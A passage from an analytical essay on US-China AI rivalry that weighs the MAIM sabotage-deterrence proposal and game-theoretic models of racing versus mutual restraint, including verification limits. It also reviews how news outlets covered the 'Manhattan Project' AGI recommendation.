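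These examples show that a vague threat can deter. But a Russian commander knows when he has sent a drone into Poland, whereas an AI company might unknowingly cross the line by improving a product its customers had asked for. Russia also gives up little by keeping its drones at home, while an AI company would have to hold back its main business without knowing by how much.

Abecassis would move the red line to something easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. This would make monitoring practical, but it would delay a lot of useful AI and forbid much of the competition that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to allow.

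### Stopping it for long enough

The first RAND response to MAIM came within days of the proposal. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that MAIM's basic threat was not credible. As Mazarr later restated their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

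Subtler methods may not stop a project either. Abecassis says that if hackers corrupt a training run, the developer can return to a copy saved before the attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, which he admits are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this slowed them without stopping them.

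The delay from sabotage is also temporary. If each attack sets a project back by two months, the attacker has to succeed every two months to keep it from advancing, while the defenders learn from every attempt.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A government that insisted on building superintelligence would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. If it also refused inspections and ignored minor attacks, other states would have good evidence of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time and information, but it concedes a lot, because the next steps against a government that had ignored every milder attack would presumably be close to war. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe this would happen, since a state that expected such a response would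 not try to build superintelligence.

Rehman and his co-authors doubt that a threat of sabotage would persuade a government to give up its project, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that the government would lose the project either way, so it may as well keep going. This argument leaves out the money the government would save by stopping early and the possibility that its rival would stop too, which might be worth more than the money.

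Delaney describes two ways sabotage might do more lasting damage. China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim that it had, and the Pentagon might then be afraid to use the model in weapons. China could also explode a few nuclear weapons high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse would wreck power grids and electronics and might set AI back by years. This would work much better than hacking, but few people would believe China would do it just to stop a training run.

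### Being believed

The general problem with the escalation ladder is that sabotage a government would plausibly risk may be too weak to stop a project, while attacks strong enough to stop it may be too dangerous to threaten convincingly.

Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Most governments also regard training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and MAIM would require them to change their minds about both. Delaney's review mentions that China has issued many "final warnings" over the years without acting on them, so American leaders might think it was bluffing.

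Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do. They say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They reject the RAND authors' description of sabotage as coercive. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its bid could count as an act of war. Starting with mild attacks would let a state prove it was serious without launching missiles.

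Attitudes may well change, but not necessarily in the same way on both sides. If China hacked an American laboratory that was training its next commercial model, the US government would be unlikely to agree that the training had provoked the attack.

The United States would probably want to deter such attacks too, and Mueller explains why a proportionate response might fail. If China were losing the AI race, it might gladly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy better American ones. The United States would then have to threaten something China valued more, and each side would be preparing to hit targets beyond AI. Mueller also notes that a state can make retaliation look more likely by putting its AI sites near civilians. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres far from cities for the opposite reason.

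Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Each superpower could wait in a crisis because its weapons would survive an attack, whereas under MAIM a state that waits may lose its chance to act. If the leading country finishes its superintelligence first, it may be able to block any attack. That gives it a reason to rush the last stage and its rival a reason to strike early. The original RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

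Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics of MAIM are often objecting to the race itself. This is partly fair, because if a country is going to race anyway, its rivals are better off discussing red lines than improvising. But MAIM's recommendations also include governments preparing attacks on one another and leaving their own projects exposed, so a critic can reasonably hold it responsible for the resulting dangers.

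### A suspicious data centre

Suppose Chinese intelligence is watching a large American data centre that runs a chatbot. An informant reports that the company has found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power. The data centre has the same chips and uses as much electricity as before. If the report is true, the data centre could now do work that used to take ten like it, perhaps including the research that leads to superintelligence.

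Say the analysts had put the chance of a hidden advance at 5% before the report. They think a real advance would produce such a report 80% of the time. Rumour, boasting or disinformation would produce one 10% of the time if there were no advance. The chance that the advance is real is now:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

China's leaders believe that they will lose to American superintelligence if the advance is real and they do nothing. They count that loss as 100, and a major war as another 100. With invented figures for how well each attack would work, their choices look like this:

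| | Covert cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping a real project | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of causing a major war | 5% | 40% |
| Expected benefit | 15 | 24 |
| Expected cost | 5 | 40 |

The cyberattack looks worthwhile, even though there is a 70% chance that the data centre is harmless. The missile strike would look worthwhile only if the leaders were more than 50% sure that the advance was real. If they saw AI as more like electricity, and so put the harm of losing the race at only 20, neither attack would make sense. Their belief in superintelligence therefore matters at least as much as anything the informant says.

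Waiting might be better than either attack. If the company needed a year to turn its discovery into superintelligence, China could spend several months gathering evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that much time. Abecassis thinks the final stage could go too fast for anyone to respond, in which case China would have to decide based on the first report.

Inspection would be less useful for detecting a new algorithm than a secret building, because inspectors could count the chips and find the expected number. To learn about the algorithm, they would have to see the code or study what the chips were doing, and the company would fear that they would copy the algorithm. If they did copy it, China could use the advance itself and would have less reason to attack, which is the better of the two outcomes in Katzke and Futerman's espionage dilemma.

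If China launched a cyberattack over an American AI advance that was never real, Washington would see an unprovoked attack on a chatbot company. If the advance was real, American officials would learn that China knew about it and might do something worse next, so they might decide to finish the project quickly. A declared escalation ladder would help only if they recognised the attack as a limited warning and knew what China wanted them to stop. If the attack went undetected, they might enter a later crisis with damaged systems. Rendall and colleagues warn that hidden cyberattacks could lead both sides to think they would win a war.

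### One estimate of the odds

Delaney estimates the odds of each step that would follow if the United States tried to build superintelligence alone. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If it did, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly predicts what states would do.

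The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. A world war would be most likely in that outcome but not certain, since the Americans might move their research to protected sites and carry on. These figures are one analyst's guesses, and a small change in any of them would alter both results. If they are roughly right, a government would be taking a large risk by relying on MAIM, or by starting a dash in the belief that China would do nothing.

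### Making attacks pointless

Some RAND researchers have since proposed the reverse of MAIM, which is to make AI projects hard to sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published in April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond.

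Mazarr has a similar plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would disperse, conceal and defend its AI facilities, keep up its investment in AI, improve its intelligence on foreign projects, and prepare the rest of society for AI-assisted attacks by terrorists and criminals. It would also promise not to attack China's AI projects if China promised not to attack American ones.

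Protection is expensive, as Mueller acknowledged in his 2025 chapter, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. But resilience has the advantage of not requiring anyone to identify a dangerous project. A data centre that can survive sabotage is a poor target whether the rival's suspicions are correct or not.

Whether dispersing and protecting data centres is safer than MAIM depends mostly on how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others, so that no country would ever be close to total victory. In that case, dispersed and protected data centres would calm both sides. Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated AI research could produce a sudden leap. If Chinese leaders expected one, they would see the same protection as preparation for it.

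## Could rivals trust each other to hold back?

Protecting AI projects against sabotage would not slow a race. Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to agree that neither will build superintelligence, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want a similar agreement not to race for AGI. The usual objection is that neither country could trust the other, because each would gain by breaking the agreement. Whether that is true depends on which of two simple models from game theory fits their situation.

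### Two games

The prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950, takes its name from a story about two suspects who are each tempted to betray the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to show how supporters of a race see AGI. Higher numbers are better, and the American payoff comes first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
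| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both countries race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Katzke and Futerman think that the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power change the payoffs:

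| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the best choice depends on the rival. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. This is a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable because neither country gains by changing course alone, but both countries prefer mutual restraint.

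The table printed in "The Manhattan Trap" fits the paper's text only if the column player's payoff comes first. Game theorists normally put the row player's payoff first. Read that way, the table gives a state 2 for holding back while its rival races and gives the racer 0, so neither would have a reason to race. The version above rearranges the numbers to account for this.

### How much trust is enough?

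Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p is more than 1 + p, or when p is above 1/9 (about 11%). The United States could therefore do better by holding back even if it thought China would probably race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance "could be far from perfect".

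The general rule is that restraint pays when p is greater than:

(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

R is the payoff for mutual restraint, T for racing alone, P for a mutual race and S for being left behind. The threshold is low here because R − T is 8 and P − S is only 1. But Katzke and Futerman chose the numbers to illustrate the game, and they say that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If being left behind were worth −20 instead of 0, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but the threshold would rise to 72%.

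Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from the first game to the second in three steps:

1. They cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers.
2. They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.
3. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the risks and might ease tensions.

They caution that only the order of the payoffs should be given much weight. That order is enough to identify the game, but how much trust a state needs in order to hold back depends on the exact numbers. With their final figures, holding back is the better choice if the state sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same.

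The third step is crucial because, after the second, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3. A state would therefore lose nothing by racing against a rival that held back, and would still gain by racing against one that raced. The third step's higher payoff for restraint assumes that cooperation works, which sceptics doubt. The argument would be stronger if it also counted the dangers against racing alone, since a lone racer can lose control of its system too.

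### A government about to finish

Katzke and Futerman give a less encouraging example, in which the United States is on the verge of superintelligence. It does better by going ahead, because a 10% risk of losing control is smaller than a 20% chance that China succeeds, which the example treats as equally bad.

The example leaves out war, even though war is the first danger on their list. Suppose that finishing the system also carries an independent risk w of a war that would be just as bad. The chance of avoiding both disasters is then 0.9 × (1 − w), while holding back gives an 80% chance of avoiding the worst. Holding back is therefore better if w is above 1/9, or about 11%, which matches the earlier threshold only by coincidence. Smaller risks can add up to the same result. A 5% risk of war and a 7% risk that the people in charge of the system take over the country would bring the total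 risk of disaster to about 20.5%, compared with 20% for holding back.

This assumes that holding back carries no risk of war, which is optimistic if China is close to finishing its own system. An agreement could also change the result by making a Chinese system less likely. If it cut that chance from 20% to 8%, the United States would do better to hold back even if racing carried no risk of war.

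### What turns one game into the other

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows progress, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, and both countries cut safety to the minimum. But the formula omits the risk of losing control, because the paper treats defeat as an immediate danger and misalignment as a future one. A government that took misalignment seriously could reach a different answer.

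The 2026 LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* includes that risk. Let q be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, and suppose this would be k times as bad as winning is good. If nobody builds, the payoff is zero. Racing alone is worth (1 − q) − kq, which is negative when q is above 1/(1 + k). Beyond that point, the game is a trust dilemma:

| How bad losing control is, compared with how good winning is | Risk above which the game is a trust dilemma |
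|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AGI because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that holds back would then have nothing to retaliate with. Ash thought deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". The table shows that this is true only if the harm from losing control is no greater than the benefit of winning.

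One reader replied that some leaders might value winning enormously, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. For such a leader, k is smaller, so restraint makes sense only at a higher level of risk.

According to the post, the harm from losing the race never turns a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but the harm does affect how much trust a country needs. Suppose there is a 20% risk of losing control, and losing control would be nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, holding back is the better choice when the rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If losing the race is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71%, so Ash's fear of losing still matters.

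### The RAND model

Despite its title, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that either game is possible. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI, and the first to do so gets a payoff of A while the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control.

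Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls from 0.5 to x. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. (Abraham and her co-authors call the second case a coordination game.)

For example, let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 0.3. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 60, or 12. A shared cost of 8 would make the game a prisoner's dilemma, and a cost of 30 would make it a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, holding back is the better choice if the probability that the rival will too is above 12/c, where c is the shared cost. That threshold is 40% if the cost is 30, and 80% if it is 15.

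Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Under that assumption, the United States should always accelerate if China does, because joining in adds no danger. They list this among the assumptions they might change. If a second country's acceleration made a catastrophe more likely, perhaps because each country would take fewer precautions, holding back would look better even when the rival was accelerating.

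In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again each round, with some chance that AGI arrives in any of them. Repetition often helps rivals cooperate because a country that cheats can expect punishment later, but this game ends when AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely in any one round, and if two careful countries earn more in the meantime than two hasty ones. The second condition is doubtful, since faster development usually brings better products sooner. A government that expects AGI within months also has little reason to fear punishment years later.

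Another RAND study, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts from a bleaker position, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each country's best policy is to sabotage the other. Repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all make this worse. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

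### When a moratorium would serve both sides

Roussel and colleagues published a model in May 2026 that asks when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. It has four variables:

- **Capability gap:** how far the leader is ahead of the follower.
- **Winner's advantage:** from 0, where a safe defeat is as good as a win, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **Cost of losing control:** measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
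- **Technological uncertainty:** how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that pauses has none. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys with differing results. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%.

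In the model, if both states pause, one of them still wins in the end, but safely. This makes a pause more attractive to the leader than a permanent ban would be.

The choices lead to four situations. The table shows how harmful losing control has to be for each one, using the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty. In the last column, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

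| Situation | Stable outcome | States are level | One state is well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, follower races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In the model, two equal rivals can agree to pause if losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. When one is well ahead, the leader would pause but the follower would still race, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If the model is right, Beijing would be harder to persuade than Washington, because China is some months behind.

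The boundaries depend heavily on the assumptions. For equal rivals, the first boundary falls from 1.6 to about 0.8 if either the uncertainty doubles or the winner's advantage drops from 1 to 0.7. It rises to 2.9 if racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%.

Roussel and his co-authors conclude that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited" but may be growing. A cost of 1.6 or even 3.6 is a low threshold for an outcome that might include human extinction, but governments don't seem to see the danger that way. As evidence that this is changing, the paper cites open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the founding of government AI safety institutes. Much of this evidence is out of date as a guide to American policy, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The AI companies' security incidents of summer 2026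 came after the paper and may have done more to change officials' minds.

### Checking that the other side has stopped

Verification leaves the payoffs alone and works by changing what each side expects. Suppose Washington needs to be 71% sure of Chinese restraint and is only 50% sure. Inspectors would catch a secret project 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that China is holding back becomes:

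0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%

Imperfect inspections are enough here. They would be much less useful in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side wants to race even if it is certain the other has stopped. An agreement would then also need penalties that make cheating unprofitable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions but say there are few concrete proposals.

In a trust dilemma, even a rational government races if it expects its rival to race. Katzke and Futerman are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that two governments might need little verification once each saw that the other was rational. Each would also have to know what the other expects, which is harder to establish than whether the other is rational.

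Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might even allow countries to make binding commitments, but an agreement not to build AGI would have to work without that help.

### What inspectors would see

Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles also sees which weapons it does have.

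Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who both contributed to the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, identify two features of a technology that make this problem worse. Inspectors have to look more closely when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals more secrets when armed forces and businesses use it widely.

Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general has both features, so they don't expect a treaty covering all AI to succeed. They argue that a superintelligence project is different because it would need the largest data centres, which rivals can see from outside, and because nobody's economy would depend on the system before it existed. A government could also keep its military AI in separate buildings, so inspectors would learn little about it.

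This would be true of a government-led dash at a dedicated site, but it is less convincing for companies, which build the most advanced AI in both countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a company that uses the same chips to serve customers, improve its AI and study safety. Counting the chips would not show how the company was using them, and closer inspection could expose customers' data and trade secrets. The companies' projects are therefore harder to distinguish from ordinary business than the programme the commission wanted.

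The claim would be weaker still if developers could spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that either change would make control harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree, though they think the most advanced systems may continue to need large clusters.

If algorithms kept improving at the threefold yearly rate Aschenbrenner estimated, a system that needed a million chips at the start of a five-year pause would need only about 4,000 at the end. A pause would probably slow research on algorithms, but it would be hard to stop people from thinking of better ones. Inspectors who at first watched a few enormous sites might eventually have to search thousands of ordinary data centres.

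### An agreement with a clock

Gan estimates how long a pause could last before cheating became too tempting. In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader when both stop, and the number of chips in each country doubles every six months. A follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited two years, it would need less than six months, because it could use many more chips.

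The leader therefore has less and less time to discover a secret project and respond. Deterring such a project takes more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also carry out safety research that the other can verify, the pause can last 25.5 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, 31.8 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the beginning.

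These dates follow from illustrative inputs, so they are poor predictions of when a real agreement would fail. Even so, they raise a problem for Plan A, in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. None of the extensions in the example comes close to five years. An agreement that also limited the number of new chips would presumably last longer, but it would restrict ordinary uses of AI too. Gan also counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets it might reveal, so the full burden could be greater.

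### What the two governments believe

The result depends mostly on four inputs. One is the chance of losing control, and experts' guesses about it differ severalfold. Two others are how bad losing control would be compared with winning, and how bad it would be to lose the race. These are partly value judgements, but they also depend on whether superintelligence could really disarm a nuclear power. The last is the chance of catching a secret project, which nobody knows because no government has tested inspections on an actual pause in AI development.

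The two governments may also estimate the risks and rewards differently, and restraint is unstable if even one of them doubts the danger. Abraham and her co-authors assume that both see the same risks and rewards, but acknowledge that real governments may not. Suppose that in the RAND example, where accelerating brings a gain of 12, Washington puts the shared cost at 30 and Beijing puts it at 8. Beijing would then accelerate whatever Washington did, and Washington would have to follow.

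But a government that doubts the danger may also doubt the value of being first. If Beijing thought being first was worth only 10 more than being second, it would gain just 2 by accelerating. Even if it put the harm from accelerating at 8, it would prefer to hold back as long as Washington did. An American campaign to convince Chinese leaders that superintelligence would decide the next war could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, unless it also convinced them of the risk of losing control.

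## How news outlets reported the dispute

The commission's recommendation set off a short burst of news coverage in November 2024, and *Superintelligence Strategy* set off another in March 2025. Few people read a 793-page report or a policy paper on deterrence, so reporters and headline writers had a lot of influence over which parts of the dispute reached the public.

Twelve English-language articles, six on each event, show some of the ways news outlets reported the dispute. The sources include Reuters, a Mexican business site and a technology newsletter. The sample is too small to show how common any practice was, and it includes nothing from the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*, whose coverage may have been better or worse.

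### Helberg's claim about China

Reuters published Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* on 19 November 2024, the day the commission released its report. The story was about 300 words long and quoted only Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who said China was racing towards AGI. Tong noted two reasons for caution, that Helberg advised Palantir's chief executive and that the commission was known for "hawkish policy proposals". But the story offered no evidence for Helberg's claim and quoted nobody who doubted it.

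The same day, Garrison Lovely complained in Obsolete that Helberg's words had appeared "unchallenged" in a story that many more people would read than the report. He thought the claim seemed more credible because it came from a commissioner behind such a long report. Readers of the story could not have known that the report contained no evidence for the claim.

The complaint is mostly fair. Reporters on deadline can't find out what Chinese leaders intend, but they could have searched the report for "AGI" in a few minutes and added a sentence on the result. Lovely did the search and published what he found within the day.

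In an expanded version of the Reuters story, Tong and Martina (2024) kept the headline and the passage on AI, and added four paragraphs about a different recommendation, to end the customs exemption for parcels worth less than $800. They quoted a second commissioner, Kimberly Glas, and mentioned that the shipping industry and pro-trade groups had lobbied against such measures. They did not mention any opposition to the AGI proposal.

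In *US commission recommends ‘Manhattan Project’ for AI*, published a day or two later, the newsletter writer Krietzberg looked for the commission's evidence for the claim and found only China's 2017 AI plan, which does not mention AGI. He asked the commission about this and got no reply. He pointed out that the commissioners had written nothing about how anyone would control the finished system. He also criticised Reuters for not asking Helberg to elaborate, although readers can't tell from a published story what a reporter asked. Finally, he doubted that AGI was possible at all, an objection that is much weaker after two years of rapid progress.

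Reporters who wrote later could quote critics of the proposal. On 20 November, Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called it a suicide race, the phrase he had used against Amodei's plan a month earlier. The Washington Times (2024) ran its article six days later without quoting him or any other opponent. The article discussed loss of control at length. Edmon Begoli, who directs an AI security centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, worried about a system so good at its task that "it can hurt us because it's misaligned". But he had said this in April, seven months before the recommendation, and the article did not discuss whether a race would make such a system more likely.

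The same article quoted Michael Kuiken, who had told a hearing that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first. His claim was more careful than Helberg's because it could be true even if China wasn't already racing to build AGI.

AI News published *Manhattan Project 2.0?* on 23 December 2024. The article quoted nobody, although its writer had had more than a month to find critics. In February 2025, Axios asked Kuiken and Randall Schriver how they had taken loss of control into account. The published excerpt doesn't include a question about how they knew what China was doing.

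### Headlines that credited Congress

The proposal came from the commission, which advises Congress and can't act for it, but The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, attributed it to Congress itself. The article's opening sentence correctly named a commission, and its last sentence said it remained to be seen how far Congress would follow the proposal, but many people see only the headline.

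Valverde (2024), in *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development*, repeated the mistake in the opening sentence, which says Congress "is considering" such a programme. The article, published by Mexico Business News, has other problems:

- It states as a fact, with no source, that China "has made significant progress in AGI development".
- It presents all ten of the commission's priority recommendations as steps towards American leadership in AGI, including those on cheap parcels and unsafe consumer products.
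- It attributes to the commission's report a passage on how AGI will settle the global balance of power. That is hard to reconcile with Lovely's finding that the report mentions AGI only where it recommends racing to build it.

MeriTalk, a trade outlet that covers government technology, attributed the proposal to "a congressional advisory body" rather than "US Congress", which made clear that no lawmaker had yet proposed anything.

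The table summarises the first six articles, counting the two Reuters versions as one.

| Article | Who or what it quotes | Tests the claim about China | Mentions loss of control | Quotes or cites a critic of the proposal | Whom the headline names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and Martina | Helberg, Glas | No | No | No | US government commission |
| Krietzberg | Helberg, Lovely, official documents and others | Yes | Yes | Yes | US commission |
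| The Decoder | The commission's report | No | No | No | US Congress |
| Valverde | The commission's report | No | No | No | US Congress |
| The Washington Times | Kuiken, Begoli and others | No | Yes | No | In the opening line, a "congressionally chartered panel" |
| AI News | Nobody | No | No | No | US |

Similar wording appeared again in March 2025, when Nolan wrote in Fortune that "U.S. policymakers" were considering a large state-funded project and Semafor wrote much the same about "congressional policymakers". Commissioners were then still trying to interest lawmakers who were busy with a budget bill.

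The confusion over whose proposal it was also matters abroad. On 30 December 2024, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance*. Its editors may have had their own reasons for calling a suggestion from 12 advisers a "US plan", and may not have copied an American headline. But a Chinese official who checked the Western press would have found headlines that seemed to confirm it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that talk of a race can help to start one, and misattributing the proposal made that talk sound more official than it was.

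### A paper by Eric Schmidt and others

*Superintelligence Strategy* lists Dan Hendrycks as its first author, ahead of Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Fortune's headline named only Schmidt, as did Gizmodo's, "Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)". Headline writers prefer names that readers recognise, and a former head of Google is much better known than the director of a safety organisation. Since Schmidt was a co-author, the headlines misled readers only about who had led the work.

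Gizmodo went further and left Hendrycks out of the article altogether, calling it "the Schmidt and Wang paper". The omission affected its main criticism, that the authors stood to profit from the dangers they described. Schmidt had a military drone company, White Stork, and Wang's Scale AI had signed a Pentagon contract that week for AI agents to help plan operations. These interests were worth reporting. But the lead author ran a non-profit group, and including him would have made the paper look less like a sales pitch. (Hendrycks also advised xAI, so he had a tie to the industry too.)

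Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) described Schmidt's co-authors as "two AI industry bosses", which is true of Wang but not Hendrycks.

Two outlets relied on Hendrycks instead. The Daily Caller News Foundation based *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War* on an interview with him, and The Washington Times (2025) reported what he had said on its podcast. *Is AI Next Superweapon?*, an article in the Indian magazine Outlook Business, mostly quoted the paper.

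The paper opposes a government-led rush to build AGI but also recommends threatening rivals' AI projects and competing hard with China. Reporters could find both recommendations in the abstract, which mentions sabotage and competitiveness. The next table shows how much of this the six articles reported. None of them examined whether China was racing to build AGI.

| Article | Who or what it quotes | Threat of sabotage | American competitiveness | Loss of control | Outside critic | Whom the headline names |
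|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan | The paper, Energy Secretary Chris Wright | Yes | One word, in a quotation | Yes | No | Schmidt |
| Gizmodo | Nobody at length | Yes | No | No | No, but the writer criticises the paper | Schmidt |
| Semafor | The paper, RAND, company letters | Yes | No | No | Yes | "Tech leaders" |
| Daily Caller News Foundation | Hendrycks, the paper | Yes | At length | Yes | No | "Defense, Tech Leaders" |
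| The Washington Times | Hendrycks | No, only "deterrence" | Briefly | Yes | No | In the opening line, an AI researcher |
| Outlook Business | The paper | Yes | Briefly | No | No | Nobody |

News outlets conveyed the paper's ideas about sabotage much better than its ideas about competitiveness. Sabotage is more startling, and the name "mutual assured AI malfunction" draws attention to it. Competitiveness is also harder to fit into a story about famous technologists warning against a race. Gizmodo wrote that Schmidt and Wang wanted countries to "go slow on AI development", although the paper urges the American armed forces to adopt AI widely.

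Both outlets that relied on Hendrycks mentioned competition with China. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it would be "extremely bad news" if the United States did not make substantial progress within two years on securing its drone supply or its capacity to make drones. He also wanted the country to improve its ability to carry out cyberattacks on data centres "as a deterrent". Readers of that interview were unlikely to think he opposed military rivalry. The interviews may explain the fuller coverage, but both outlets are conservative and may have been more interested in national strength.

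Nolan's Fortune article stressed caution and cooperation, and did not mention sabotage or the paper's three-part plan until near the end. The next day, a Fortune newsletter ran a shortened version under Nolan's name (Nusca 2025, *The problem with a 'Manhattan Project' for AGI*). It kept the warning about a race and the call for international cooperation, but dropped deterrence, sabotage and competitiveness. Anyone who read only the newsletter would have thought Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were mainly asking governments, companies and universities to work together.

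Semafor was the only one of the six outlets to quote outside experts who disagreed with the paper. It reported RAND's objections that cloud computing made a project unlikely to depend on a few buildings that an attacker could knock out, and that rivals had struggled to track each other's nuclear programmes and would find software even harder to track. RAND had responded within days of the paper's release, too late for Fortune's first story but in time for the *Washington Times* article of 21 March.

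Semafor then contrasted the paper with letters in which OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Trump administration to help keep the United States ahead of China. This overstated the disagreement. Anthropic wanted tighter chip export controls, and Hendrycks and his co-authors also wanted governments to track advanced chips and stop smugglers, though mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and other rogue actors.

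### Studies of race framing

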